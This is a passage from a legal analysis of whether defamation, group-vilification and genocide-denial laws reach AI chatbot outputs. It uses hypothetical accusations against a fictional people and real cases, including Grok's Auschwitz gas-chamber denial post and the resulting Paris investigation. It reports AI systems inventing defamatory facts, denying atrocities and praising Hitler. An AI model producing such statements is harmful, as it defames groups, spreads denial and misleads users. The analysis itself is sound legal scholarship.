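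Starbuck's case is close to the one Volokh had in mind. Starbuck complained on X in December 2023 and again in February 2024, tagging Google executives. A Google employee tried to help him, failed and resigned. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements in the lawsuit date from after the second letter. Google objected that he hadn't given the letters' contents in his complaint, and that its lawyers aren't responsible for the AI's outputs. Adams found it possible that the letters listed the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible, which was enough at this stage. At trial, Starbuck will have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

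The first of the notice theory's two weaknesses is that a denial proves little. In *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977), a federal appeals court held that a publisher need not accept a denial, however vehement, because accused people often deny things. A letter from a Tarevi association insisting on its people's innocence would therefore achieve less than one enclosing the findings of an official inquiry. Output A is the strongest case here because a complainant can attach the judgments of the United Nations tribunal for Rwanda. For output C, the northern neighbour might send its own letter.

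The other weakness is that a model can repeat a falsehood in words that nobody has complained about. After the publisher's first letter in Munich, a new search produced a different text with similar substance. Narrow claims are easier to stop. According to a court document in the Hamm case, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the clinic first switched its chatbot off, then added an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that suppressed the word "Facharzt" (medical specialist), after which the false titles stopped. A filter on "Tarevi" and "Sarn Bridge" would also stop output B, but it would block every accurate answer about what happened there too.

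#### Actual malice and the mind of a model

Without notice, actual malice is very hard to prove. The Supreme Court has explained recklessness as publishing despite serious doubts about the truth, and a language model has no doubts in any sense that the law recognises. Engineers can estimate how uncertain a model is from the probabilities it gives to different words, but a low probability is not a person's decision to publish regardless. In any case, the state of mind that counts is that of the company's staff, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing that the output would probably be false. (Criminal laws on denial raise a similar problem, often with a stricter test of intent.)

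Starbuck's more unusual theory is that Google's AI confessed to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google replied that he must have manipulated the chatbot into saying so. Adams called the theory sensational but let it proceed, reasoning that the AI might be able to examine its own design and report on it accurately. This is generous even for an early stage of a case. A chatbot does not ordinarily have access to its developers' intentions, and it will often agree with a user who presses it. Starbuck also says the same system invented an ex-wife and a criminal record for him, which is a reason to doubt its confession.

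Internal test results would be much better evidence. General knowledge that a model makes mistakes did not count as actual malice in *Walters*. But suppose a provider's own tests show that its model accuses the Tarevi of the massacre in 3% of answers, and an employee who understands that the accusation is false decides not to fix it. The company knows about a particular falsehood, even though it cannot predict which user will receive it next. A court could reasonably treat the test results like a complaint the company had received. This would give companies a reason not to run such tests, but negligence law could counter that by treating the failure to test as a fault.

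### Is the user the real author?

A provider can also reply that the user asked for the statement. This argument has some force, because a model writes nothing until someone prompts it and a determined person can get it to write almost anything. A user who requests twenty posts denying the Holocaust seems partly responsible for them, and can be liable if they publish them. But defamation law has long allowed claims against both the source of a falsehood and those who repeat it, so the user's responsibility does not automatically release the provider.

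The reply is weakest when the user learned the falsehood from the answer. Someone who asks what happened at Sarn Bridge and is told about a Tarevi massacre has contributed only a question. German copyright law offers a workable test. In a dispute over song lyrics that a chatbot reproduced, the judges held that the operator controls the output, though control can pass to a user who provokes it. They also held that a simple prompt is not provocation. By that standard, the user is not the author of outputs A, B or C, since all three answer ordinary questions. The case has gone to appeal.

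Leading questions are harder to judge because they already contain the accusation. A model that answers "Why did the Tarevi kill those villagers?" with a motive has accepted that they did. The Munich case was similar, since the word "scam" came from the search and the overview answered "Yes". Google was in a weak position to blame the user because its autocomplete had suggested the word. Even when the wording is entirely the user's, a model can reject a false premise, and a provider that presents its product as a source of answers should expect questions based on rumours.

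Providers hold the conversation logs, so they can usually show whether a user manipulated the model. Claimants should therefore save the whole exchange, not just the offending sentence. To prove publication, they also need to find a real reader. The 1,000 answers that the Tarevi's expert collected would show how often the model makes the accusation, but the provider could object that the expert requested them all on the claimant's behalf. The Tarevi would still have to find an ordinary user who asked about the bridge and got output B.

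## Can a group sue over defamation or vilification?

A Tarevi claimant who finds such a user still has to show that the answer was about her. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a false statement about a group defames no one unless readers would reasonably take it to refer to particular members. Some other countries protect the group itself. Vilification laws, which prohibit publicly degrading people or inciting hatred of them because of race, religion or similar traits, do not require harm to a particular person's reputation.

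### Words about a class

The leading English case is *Knupffer v London Express Newspaper, Limited* (1944), decided by the House of Lords. In July 1941, the Daily Express described Young Russia, a group of Russian émigrés, as "quislings" through whom Hitler hoped to build a movement inside the Soviet Union. The group had about 2,000 members, of whom 24 lived in Britain. Knupffer headed the British branch, and four acquaintances testified that they had thought of him when they read the article. The trial judge awarded him £3,500, but he lost on appeal.

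In such a case, the judge first decides whether the words can refer to the claimant, and only then whether readers actually made the connection. Knupffer failed on the first question. The article mentioned France and the United States but not England, and nothing in it pointed to one member more than another. His friends had thought of him because they knew him. A Tarevi claimant's neighbours might think of her for the same reason when they read output B, but that would not help her either.

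The law lords did not set a maximum size for a group. Lord Atkin thought claims over large groups usually fail because people tend to generalise, and nobody takes a statement such as "all lawyers were thieves" to apply to every lawyer. Lord Porter considered the size of the class, the generality of the charge and its extravagance all relevant, but none of them conclusive. He thought every member of a body of any size might have a claim if the libel was that nobody could join without having committed a murder. Output B is also an accusation of murder, but people are born Tarevi, so it doesn't implicate each of them in that way.

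### The American small-group rule

American courts often start from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law. The Digital Media Law Project's *Who Can Sue For Defamation* explains that the Restatement allows a member of a defamed group to sue if the group is so small that readers would reasonably take the statement to refer to that member, or if the circumstances point to that member in particular. Courts have often allowed claims where the group had 25 or fewer members, but this number is a guide, not a fixed limit.

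Judge Irving Kaufman applied this rule in *Neiman-Marcus v. Lait* (1952), a case about a Dallas department store. The book *U.S.A. Confidential* claimed that some Neiman-Marcus models were call girls, that the saleswomen were too, at lower prices, and that most of the salesmen were gay, which was a damaging accusation at the time. All nine models sued, along with 15 of the 25 salesmen and 30 of the 382 saleswomen. Kaufman allowed the salesmen's claim to continue because an accusation against most of a small group casts suspicion on all of it. He dismissed the saleswomen's claim because nobody had shown him a case in which a member of so large a group could sue, and he thought no reasonable reader would connect the passage with any individual saleswoman. The defendants had not challenged the models' claim on the ground of group size.

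The size of a group only roughly predicts whether a member's claim will succeed. Kaufman cited a failed claim over a statement about the ten to twelve owners of downtown car parks in Washington. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a claim in 1977 by about twenty police officers after a newspaper accused one unnamed officer. Yet an Oklahoma footballer won a claim over a report that his team of 60 to 70 players had used amphetamines, partly because he was well known as a member. Some courts have therefore replaced the test of group size with a test of the "intensity of suspicion" that falls on each person.

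Mahoney (2019) describes the best-known recent example, *Elias v. Rolling Stone*. In 2014, the magazine published a false story about a gang rape at a University of Virginia fraternity, which its reporter thought had about 82 members. In 2017, a federal appeals court let members the story had not named go ahead with a claim, because readers could infer that all of them had known about such rapes. Mahoney thinks the court was wrong and prefers a limit of about 25 members, so that journalists know in advance when they can safely report on an institution's failings.

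Output B contains a similar accusation of guilty knowledge, that the Tarevi "have covered it up ever since". But few readers would believe that an entire people, including those born after 1993, knew a secret, though they could believe it of everyone in one fraternity.

Claims based on nationality have also failed. A New York court dismissed a suit by a Nigerian businessman, on behalf of himself and 500 others, over a *60 Minutes* report on Nigerians who did business with Americans (cited in Florida District Court of Appeal, 1997). The Supreme Court upheld a criminal group-libel law in *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952), but that precedent does not give a people its own civil claim.

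The American rule shows little sign of changing soon. In 2026, members of the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, approved a draft of the third version. According to the institute's *Torts* page, the draft's section on groups is headed "Defamation Of and Concerning Individual Members of a Group", so the claimant is still the individual.

### The Montreal taxi drivers

The most thorough modern discussion of the problem comes from Quebec, where private law derives from French civil law but reaches much the same result. On 17 November 1998, the radio host André Arthur complained on air about Montreal's taxis. He asked why there were so many incompetent drivers and why the working language was Creole or Arabic in a French and English city. He used a racial slur for Creole, said he suspected drivers could buy their exam results, and called the Arab drivers arrogant and often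 rude.

Farès Bou Malhab, a driver whose mother tongue was Arabic, brought a class action for every licensed taxi driver on the Island of Montreal whose mother tongue was Arabic or Creole. Of these roughly 1,100 drivers, at most about 20 had heard the programme. The trial judge accepted that the evidence did not prove an injury to each driver. He still ordered Arthur and the station's owner to pay C$220,000, or C$200 for each driver, to a non-profit drivers' association. The Court of Appeal reversed this decision, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the reversal by six votes to one in *Bou Malhab v. Diffusion Métromédia CMR inc* (2011).

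Quebec law requires a fault, an injury and a causal link between them. By this stage, nobody disputed that the remarks were wrongful, so the case depended on whether there was an injury. Justice Marie Deschamps, writing for the majority, asked whether an ordinary person would have believed that the remarks damaged the reputation of each driver personally. It did not matter how many drivers had listened, because a reputation depends on what other people think. The class action did not relax the test, because it is a procedure for combining claims and each claim must be valid on its own. In her view, a group without legal personality has no right to a reputation.

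Deschamps listed factors that help to decide whether an attack on a group reaches its members:

- the size of the group
- how organised and homogeneous it is, how visible its members are, and whether it has historically been stigmatised
- the claimant's position in it
- how specific the accusation is and whether it covers the whole group
- how serious and how plausible the accusation is
- the speaker, the medium and the wider context.

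No single factor is decisive, and Deschamps did not rule out a claim by a group this large, but most of the factors weighed against the drivers. They shared a job and belonged to two visible minorities, but they had no common organisation, and cleanliness or knowledge of the streets varies from one driver to the next. The accusations were vague and sweeping, and they came from a well-known polemicist on a sensationalist show. Deschamps thought an ordinary listener would not have believed them.

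Justice Rosalie Abella dissented. Arthur had singled out the Arab and Haitian drivers, a large but definite group, and she thought an ordinary person would think less of them after hearing him. She complained that the Court of Appeal had given its ordinary person the outlook of "an ordinary third-year law student". In Inforrm's *Bou Malhab v Diffusion Métromedia CMR Inc* (2011), the barrister Hugh Tomlinson cites a newspaper report in which Bou Malhab described insults from passengers after the broadcast, which gives Abella's view some support. Tomlinson still accepts that the result fits the common law, and suggests that a broadcasting regulator or, in extreme cases, the criminal law should deal with such remarks.

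Several of the majority's reasons would not help an AI provider. Output B gives a place, a year and a number of victims, in the tone of an encyclopaedia. Deschamps noted that a reliable medium can make an implausible accusation more believable, and the Hamburg judges in the Campact case thought that users would give Grok's posts extra weight. Systematic errors that come from old slanders will also tend to concern peoples who have long been stigmatised. The group's size and diversity would still help the provider, and might defeat the claim by themselves.

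A local community might have a stronger claim than a nation. In *Ortenberg v. Plamondon* (1915), a Quebec court allowed a Jewish merchant's claim over a speech against the Jews of Quebec City, who numbered 75 families in a population of 80,000. But a chatbot that writes about "the Tarevi" in general does not single out the 75 Tarevi families in one town, even if their neighbours read it.

### Does repetition to millions change the rule?

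The usual explanation for the rule is that a statement about a large group does less injury to each member. This explanation is somewhat weaker for an AI system's systematic errors, because the audience can be very large too.

Suppose there are 300,000 Tarevi, and 3,000 people read output B and believe it. If each of them later deals with five Tarevi as an employer, landlord or neighbour, that makes 15,000 encounters, or one for every twenty Tarevi. If three million people believe it, the average Tarevi has fifty. On these figures, each member of the large group is worse off than a member of a small group that a local newspaper has defamed.

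However, the common-law test depends on what the words mean, and having more readers does not change their meaning. The Daily Express was a national newspaper, but none of the Law Lords mentioned its circulation in their speeches. The *Rolling Stone* article had 2.7 million page views, according to Mahoney, but the appeal depended on what it implied about the members of one fraternity.

The calculation also counts a different kind of harm, discrimination. A landlord who turns away a Tarevi born in 2001 is prejudiced against her people. He doesn't think she was at Sarn Bridge in 1993, so the proper complaint is discrimination. Deschamps similarly accepted that racist speech can have a harmful effect on its audience but denied that a defamation claim is always the right response.

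Damages would be another difficulty. At the Montreal trial judge's rate of C$200 per person, 300,000 Tarevi would receive C$60 million for one sentence. Other peoples could bring similar claims over unwelcome passages in history books, some of which would be true but expensive to defend. Inforrm quotes Sébastien Grammond, then a law dean at the University of Ottawa, who warned that religious groups could use such claims to silence criticism of their religion.

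These objections are convincing against a claim for damages but weaker against a claim for a correction, since one corrected answer benefits every member and there is no money to divide. A legislature could reasonably let a representative association ask for a correction. But this would be a new right, because repetition alone does not turn a statement about a people into a statement about one of its members.

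### Countries that recognise the group

#### France

French defamation law has a small-group rule. The Supreme Court of Canada found in its survey of foreign law that ten surgeons in a medical team had sued successfully in France, but a claim over the Catholic clergy in general had failed. Separately, Article 32 of the 1881 press law makes it an offence to publicly defame a person or group because of their origin or their membership of a particular ethnicity, nation, race or religion. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a fine of €45,000. Prosecutors can act without a complaint from a member of the group, and anti-racism associations that have existed for at least five years can join the case and claim damages.

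The offence requires an allegation of a specific fact that harms the group's honour. Output B easily qualifies because it alleges a massacre at a named place in a given year. French law also presumes bad faith, so the defendant has to prove either that the statement is true or that it acted in good faith, usually by showing that it seriously inquired into the facts. A provider whose model made up the massacre could hardly show such an inquiry.

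The difficulty is finding someone to convict. French law generally exempts companies from criminal liability for press offences and pursues individuals in a fixed order, starting with the director of the publication. For online material, the director is liable as the main offender if the message's content was set before the public received it. That rule suits an article or a recorded broadcast, but a chatbot composes its answer after the user asks. The statement also has to be public, because defaming an ethnic group in private is only a minor offence, with a fine of up to €1,500.

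#### Germany

Germany's insult laws protect individuals, but courts accept that a speaker can insult them by using a collective term. The group has to be clearly bounded and small enough for the insult to reach each member. In 1995, the Federal Constitutional Court considered several convictions over the slogan "soldiers are murderers". It reasoned that the larger the group, the less an insult affects any one member, so a remark about all the world's soldiers insults none of them, but a remark about the German armed forces might insult individual members. In 2016, the same court overturned two convictions for displaying "ACAB" ("all cops are bastards"), because the lower courts had not shown that the slogan referred to a manageable group of officers.

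German courts have made an exception. In 1979, the Federal Court of Justice ruled for a man whose Jewish grandfather had died at Auschwitz. He wanted an injunction against a neighbour who had put up notices describing the murder of the Jews as a Zionist swindle. The court held that the persecution had singled out Jews as a group, and that respect for this fate was part of the personal dignity of each of them living in Germany. A single descendant could therefore sue over a denial that named nobody. The court relied heavily on Germany's own history and its special relationship with its Jewish citizens, so it is unclear whether a Tutsi survivor living in Germany could use this precedent to sue over output A.

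A newer offence, in force since 2021, covers hateful content sent to a member of the targeted group who did not ask for it. The content must attack human dignity by insulting, maliciously disparaging or slandering an ethnic or religious group. The offence does not require an audience, so a chatbot's private answers are not excluded. A Tarevi schoolgirl who asks a chatbot about Sarn Bridge has asked for history, not slander, but the provider would argue that she requested the answer. Prosecutors would also have to prove intent.

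#### India

India's criminal law appears the most favourable to groups, at least as written. An imputation about "an association or collection of persons as such" can be defamation under an explanation to the offence, which the 2023 criminal code kept from the penal code of 1860. The statement need only reach one reader, and the accused need only have had reason to believe that it would harm the group's reputation. A detailed complaint to the provider might therefore be enough to establish fault.

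But the Indian Supreme Court has read "collection" narrowly. In 1965, it accepted that a newspaper had defamed the prosecuting staff of one town, Aligarh. In *G. Narasimhan v. T.V. Chokkappa* (1972), it required the defamed group to be definite and identifiable. In *S. Khushboo v. Kanniammal* (2010), an actress faced 23 complaints after she spoke tolerantly of premarital sex. Some alleged that she had defamed Tamil women. The court quashed them all, partly because she had not defamed a definite group. The Tarevi are better defined than the group in that case, but an Indian court would probably still find a whole people too indefinite.

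### Vilification laws

Insults, threats and even some true statements can break a vilification law, because it does not require a false statement of fact. This helps a people that cannot show damage to any one member's reputation. Whether a statement breaks the law depends on the audience, the speaker's reasons or intent, and the likely effect.

| Law | Audience | Reason or intent | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
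| Australia: Racial Discrimination Act, section 18C (civil) | An act "otherwise than in private" | Done because of race, colour, or national or ethnic origin | Reasonably likely to offend, insult, humiliate or intimidate a person or group |
| South Africa: Equality Act, section 10, as revised in *Qwelane* (civil) | Publishing, propagating, advocating or communicating words | A reasonable reader could see a clear intention to cause harm and promote hatred | No proof of actual harm |
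| Germany: Criminal Code, section 130(1) (criminal) | A manner suited to disturbing the public peace | Intent, including knowing acceptance of a risk | Incites hatred or violence, or attacks human dignity by insulting, maliciously disparaging or slandering a group |
| Canada: Criminal Code, section 319(2) (criminal) | Any communication except private conversation | Wilful | Promotes hatred of an identifiable group; no proof that anyone came to hate it |

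A public post by Grok would meet the audience requirement in every country in the table. It is less clear that private answers would. A Canadian provider would argue that a chat is a private conversation, and prosecutors could reply that the company offers the same conversation to anyone with an internet connection. In Australia, an act is not private if it causes words to reach the public. A court could treat a thousand identical answers to strangers as communication to the public, but it would have to consider the chats together.

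#### Reasons and intent

Under section 18C, race has to be one of the reasons for the act, but the person responsible need not have intended to hurt anyone. In *Creek v Cairns Post* (2001), a newspaper published a photograph of an Aboriginal woman at a rough bush camp. The judge accepted that the picture was likely to offend or humiliate her, but she lost because race was not the newspaper's reason for using it. A provider has a similar defence. Nobody at the company chose the sentence about Sarn Bridge, and the company released the model to make money, not because of anyone's ethnicity.

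A claimant might answer that the reason can be inferred from the text itself. In *Toben v Jones* (2003), the Federal Court upheld an order against a website that denied the Holocaust and disparaged Jews who objected, inferring the author's reason for publishing largely from the material. That reasoning is harder to apply when the text has no human author. It would be easier to apply if someone at the company had written an instruction on a racial topic, as happened with Grok's "white genocide" posts in May 2025.

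South African law avoids this problem because the test is how a reasonable reader would understand the words. In 2008 the columnist Jon Qwelane attacked gay people in a Sunday newspaper, and the case reached the Constitutional Court in *Qwelane v South African Human Rights Commission* (2021). The court struck out a ban on merely "hurtful" words as too vague. It also held that words count as hate speech only if they appear to show a clear intention both to cause or incite harm and to promote hatred. It still found that Qwelane's column was hate speech.

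This law is probably the easiest of the four to apply to a machine, because a provider could not escape liability by proving that nobody meant any harm. Grok's praise of Hitler would be a strong case under it. Output B is a less certain case because its tone is flat, though its accusation is grave. A provider could argue that a reader who knows the answer comes from a chatbot would see an error, not a clear intention to promote hatred.

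The German and Canadian offences depend on the state of mind of real people. In *R. v. Keegstra* (1990), which concerned an Alberta teacher who taught his pupils antisemitic conspiracy theories, the Supreme Court of Canada interpreted "wilfully" to cover speakers who want to promote hatred and those who foresee that they are certain or almost certain to do so. Ordinary negligence is not enough. An executive who has read internal tests in which the model produces accusations against the Tarevi can be practically certain that it will produce more. Prosecutors would still have to prove that she foresaw hatred as an almost certain result, and she could reply that she expected most users to dismiss the accusations.

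The German standard is somewhat lower, because a person need only recognise a serious possibility and accept it. An employee who ignores a detailed complaint might come close to meeting it, if the employee had a legal duty to act. Germany does not convict companies of crimes, although authorities can fine a company when one of its managers commits an offence.

#### Effects and exemptions

Australian courts do not treat every offensive statement as unlawful, and the judge in *Creek* required "profound and serious effects" rather than mere slights. Section 18D also exempts several kinds of speech if the speaker acted reasonably and in good faith, including statements made for a genuine academic, scientific or other public interest purpose, fair and accurate reports, and fair comment that the speaker genuinely believes. A provider would naturally describe a chatbot that answers history questions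 as serving the public interest.

In *Eatock v Bolt* (2011), a columnist who had accused fair-skinned Aboriginal people of choosing their identity for personal advantage could not rely on the exemptions, partly because he had got important facts wrong. A provider that kept repeating the same false accusation after receiving a careful correction would also struggle to show that it had acted reasonably. Accuracy also matters in Canada, which allows a defence of truth and another for statements on matters of public interest that the speaker reasonably believed to be true.

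The civil laws also make it easier to find a claimant. In *Wertheim v Haddad* (2025), two leaders of Australia's main Jewish organisation sued a preacher over antisemitic lectures. They did not have to show that he had been talking about them personally, and the Federal Court ordered him to take the lectures down.

### The three test outputs

An ordinary defamation claim over Output B, the accusation against the Tarevi, fails if the claimant is the whole people or a member chosen at random. A small group of Tarevi might succeed. If only one Tarevi militia unit, of twenty men, was near Sarn Bridge in 1993, local readers could reasonably take the accusation to refer to its surviving members, even though the output doesn't mention the unit. France's offence of racial defamation fits B best, if Grok or another system posted it publicly and prosecutors can identify a responsible individual. In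 Australia, a public post accusing an entire people of murder and a cover-up could well cause serious enough offence, but the claimant would need evidence that ethnicity was a reason for publishing it. A German or Canadian prosecution is unlikely unless someone at the company knew about the accusation and let it continue.

Output A, the denial of the Rwandan genocide, does not accuse any living person. A survivor could argue that it implies everyone who testified lied, but a common-law court would find that it does not refer to that survivor. The German ruling of 1979 could support an injunction if courts extend it beyond the Holocaust. In Australia, *Toben* shows that denial can breach section 18C, but the website in that case also insulted Jews directly, whereas output A presents denial as balance. Its mild tone also makes incitement to hatred hard to establish under South African or Canadian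 law. Laws that specifically punish denial fit output A better.

A claim over Output C, the wrong date of independence, fails under all these laws. Having been a province is no disgrace, so the error damages nobody's reputation, and it expresses no contempt for the Tarevi. A patriotic Tarevi might find it offensive, especially if the northern neighbour still claims the territory, but an Australian court would probably regard it as a mere slight. The claim would fail even if a million schoolchildren had received the same wrong date.

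## Do laws against denying atrocities apply to AI companies?

Denial laws make it a criminal offence to publicly deny, justify or grossly trivialise genocide or other atrocity crimes. Prosecutors do not have to show that the words referred to a particular person, the requirement that defeats most defamation claims by groups. But these laws were written with human deniers in mind. They generally require a public statement and someone who intended to make it, and an AI output may involve neither.

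### Which denials are crimes

France's Gayssot Act of 1990 added Holocaust denial to the offences in the country's press law of 1881, and parliament extended the offence to other atrocities in 2017. Germany has punished Holocaust denial as a separate offence since 1994, under section 130(3) of its Criminal Code, and added a broader offence in 2022. The EU's 2008 Framework Decision on racism and xenophobia requires member states to criminalise some forms of denial.

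| Law | Crimes that qualify | Must a court have established them? | Effect required |
|---|---|---|---|
| France: Gayssot Act | Crimes against humanity as defined for the Nuremberg trial | Yes. The perpetrators belonged to an organisation condemned at Nuremberg, or a French or international court convicted them | None |
| France: 2017 extension | Other genocides, crimes against humanity, enslavement and war crimes | Yes, through a conviction by a French or international court | None |
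| Germany: section 130(3) | Genocidal acts under Nazi rule | No | Suited to disturbing the public peace |
| Germany: section 130(5), from 2022 | Genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes against an ethnic, religious or similar group | No | Suited to inciting hatred or violence and to disturbing the public peace |
| EU: Framework Decision | Nazi crimes, and other genocides, crimes against humanity and war crimes | Each state may choose to require this | Likely to incite violence or hatred; a state may also require a threat to public order, or threatening, abusive or insulting conduct |

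In France, the maximum sentence is one year in prison and a fine of €45,000. In Germany, it is five years in prison for denying Nazi genocide and three years for the newer offence.

Requiring an earlier judgment partly settles who decides what happened. A French court trying a denier can rely on the judges who convicted the perpetrators and need not hold its own historical inquiry. But the law does not cover crimes that no French or international court ever tried. Denying the Armenian genocide is therefore not an offence under this law, even though Ottoman courts-martial convicted some of those responsible for the massacres.

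France's Court of Cassation has held that insinuation, pretended doubt, or grossly understating the number of victims in bad faith can amount to the offence of contesting the Holocaust. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court is more cautious about punishing statements that only play down the crimes. In 2018 it let stand the conviction of Ursula Haverbeck, a repeat offender, reasoning that outright denial of the Nazi genocide itself threatens the public peace. On the same day it overturned another man's conviction for trivialising Nazi crimes, because the lower courts had not shown such a threat.

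Softened answers of the kind that Ortu and colleagues mostly found may therefore mislead a pupil badly without breaking either country's law.

### The Auschwitz post

In mid-November 2025, Grok replied in French to a post on X by a convicted Holocaust denier. The reply said that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus" rather than for mass executions. It added that the accepted account survived because of restrictive laws and a cultural taboo. Deniers have made this argument for decades.

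The post had more than a million views before it disappeared. The Auschwitz Memorial objected publicly. In later replies, the Grok account called the post an error and cited evidence that the Nazis had murdered more than a million people at the camp. These replies are useful as a correction but are weak evidence of what caused the error.

Several French ministers reported the post to the Paris prosecutor, as French law requires of officials who learn of a suspected crime. The anti-racism association SOS Racisme and the human rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH) also complained. The LDH mentions its complaint in *Perquisition dans les locaux de X* (2026).

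The prosecutor's office was already investigating X. According to Parquet de Paris (2025), that inquiry began after a member of parliament and a senior official filed reports in January 2025 alleging foreign interference through X's algorithm. Prosecutors added the Auschwitz post to the inquiry, and later Grok's sexual deepfakes.

On 3 February 2026, investigators searched X's French offices. The Paris prosecutor's office also summoned Elon Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, as the managers of X "in fact and in law" at the relevant time (Parquet de Paris, 2026). Neither attended. They were not required to, and prosecutors said their absence would not delay the inquiry, according to Bernama's *France opens judicial probe into Musk and X after interview no-show* (2026).

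On 6 May, prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. The announcement by the Paris public prosecutor, Beccuau (2026), lists nine suspected offences. The last is denial of a crime against humanity "facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok", and most of the others concern sexual images or data. Beccuau asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies (X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp and xAI) under formal investigation. If they did not respond to a summons, the judges could issue a warrant, which would have the same effect as placing them under formal investigation.

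Some news reports described this as criminal charges. Judges decide whether to place someone under formal investigation (*mise en examen*), and they need serious or consistent evidence that the person took part in the offence. This step falls well short of a conviction and need not lead to a trial.

The judges had announced no such decision by late August 2026. Noude (2026) reports in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* that Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the prosecutor's office, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, in a book due out on 2 September. The only procedural step made public over the summer concerned child protection. The association e-Enfance announced in *Pédocriminalité en ligne, contenus sexuels générés par IA* (2026) that it had joined the case as a civil party.

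X denies wrongdoing. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) records that in July 2025 the company called the original inquiry "politically motivated" and accused prosecutors of distorting French law to restrict free speech. In February 2026, X called the search "staged" and the allegations "baseless", while Musk called it a "political attack". In May, he posted insults about the French authorities, according to *Musk rants at French prosecutors probing his X platform* (AFP, 2026). In these responses, X and Musk attack the prosecutors' motives but do not explain how Grok came to deny the gas chambers.

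### Associations as claimants

LDH's complaint illustrates how French law allows a denial case to proceed without an individual victim. As in racial defamation cases, an established association can join as a civil party if its statutes give it a suitable purpose. It can claim damages, see the case file and, if the prosecutor does nothing, start the criminal case itself. It does not have to show that the statement injured one of its members.

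When someone was accused of glorifying or denying atrocities, French law once let an association take legal action only if it defended the French Resistance or people deported during the Second World War. The Communauté rwandaise de France, an association of Rwandans in France, challenged the restriction, and in 2015 the Constitutional Council struck it down because it excluded the victims of other atrocities. A people still cannot sue in its own name, but an association can do much the same on its behalf.

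Such an association brings money and expertise that a single survivor may not have. But it has its own views on which cases deserve attention, and the rule doesn't help a people with no established association in France. Even with an association's backing, a case fails if an element of the offence is missing.

### Finding an offender in France

The content of the Auschwitz post would not prevent a conviction. The SS ran the camp, the Nuremberg tribunal declared the SS a criminal organisation, and the post contested the purpose of the gas chambers. The post was also clearly public, because anyone on X could read it.

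#### The responsible person

It is much harder to identify who committed the offence. For denial, as for racial defamation, the director of an online publication is the main offender only if the content was recorded before the public received it. Prosecutors might argue that Grok's reply meets this condition because it existed on a server for a moment before X displayed it. But the rule holds directors responsible because they had a chance to check what they published, and nobody can check a reply in a fraction of a second.

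If the director is not liable as the main offender, the author can be prosecuted instead or, failing an author, the "producer" of the online service. The Court of Cassation has described a producer as the person who took the initiative to create a service for exchanging opinions on topics chosen in advance. Grok's reply has no human author, so a prosecutor could argue that the producer was whoever decided to let Grok answer posts on X. The description doesn't fit perfectly, though, because Grok answers questions on any topic.

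The Constitutional Council limited this form of liability in 2011, holding that the creator of a discussion site is not criminally liable merely because of a user's message that he did not know about before it appeared. Beccuau's office could reply that no user wrote the Auschwitz post. The defence would say that the principle behind the ruling, that the law may not conclusively presume guilt, also protects the creator of a chatbot.

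The evidence against the two managers also differs. Yaccarino left X in July 2025, four months before the Auschwitz post, so she can hardly be responsible for it. Musk controlled both X and xAI in November, and the Hamburg judges in the Campact case found that xAI operates the Grok account. But controlling a company does not necessarily mean directing what it publishes, and he could argue that someone else ran Grok day to day.

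#### Intent

Denial is an intentional offence. French courts can usually infer intent from the words, because someone who writes that the gas chambers were for disinfection knows what they are contesting. That inference does not work for AI-generated text, because nobody chose the words.

Prosecutors would therefore need evidence about the people behind Grok. The best evidence would be an instruction to question the official history of the Holocaust. A decision to loosen safeguards would also help if internal tests had shown that doing so would lead to denial. Without either, the case would depend on what happened after the complaints. An employee who read the post, understood it and decided to leave it up made a choice that a court can judge, but an employee who took two days to reach it in a queue was at most careless.

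#### Complicity

Beccuau's word "facilitated" suggests another theory, that a user committed the denial and the people behind Grok helped. The denial offence does not use that word, but French criminal law defines an accomplice partly as someone who knowingly facilitates another person's crime through help or assistance.

The theory fits the Auschwitz post poorly if the main offender is the denier whom Grok answered. He had already published his own post, and helping after an offence does not normally make someone an accomplice unless the two had agreed on it beforehand. The theory would fit better if a user asked Grok for a denial and then published the result. Even then, prosecutors must show that someone at the company knew what kind of offence they were assisting, and general awareness that people misuse chatbots is probably too vague.

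#### The companies

Companies' exemption from criminal liability for press offences also covers denial, in print and online. Beccuau's request names three companies, but her statement does not specify which suspects are linked to which offences. The companies may be held liable for the suspected data offences, but the exemption should protect them from a conviction for denial.

The Framework Decision requires member states to be able to hold companies liable for denial when a senior manager commits it for the company's benefit, or when poor supervision makes it possible. France's exemption for companies is hard to reconcile with that duty. The exemption made sense for newspapers, whose directors could read each edition before it was printed, but when a chatbot produces the denial, there may be no individual to prosecute.

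### Fines in Germany

In Germany, companies face regulatory fines instead of convictions. The fine can reach €10 million when a manager intentionally commits an offence that breaches the company's duties or enriches it, and authorities can increase it to remove any profit from the offence. The Framework Decision permits this approach because the fines it requires may be non-criminal.

A company can also be fined if a manager failed to supervise the business properly and proper supervision would have prevented an offence or made it much harder. The manager need only have been negligent. This rule would fit a provider that released a model without testing its answers about the Holocaust.

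But the fine still requires an offence that supervision could have prevented, and a model cannot commit one. If no employee intended a denial or knowingly accepted the risk of one, a court may find no offence on which to base the fine. The German approach avoids the need to identify a publication director, as French law requires, but it does not solve the problem of intent. A legislature could solve it with a new law that penalises failing to take reasonable precautions against denial, whether or not any human denied anything.

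### Private answers and users who ask for denial

The French offence would probably not apply if the same words about Auschwitz had appeared in a private chat, because an online statement is not public if it is private correspondence. In 2013, the Court of Cassation found that insults on a social media account open to only a few approved contacts were not public, because the readers formed a "community of interest". Strangers who use the same chatbot have no such bond, which helps the prosecution, although each of them receives an answer that nobody else can see.

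German courts treat a statement as public if a larger circle of people without close personal ties could have perceived it. A single chat does not meet that test. A prosecutor could try arguing that thousands of identical answers together count as one public statement, but criminal courts must not stretch an offence beyond its wording, and accepting that argument would come close to doing so.

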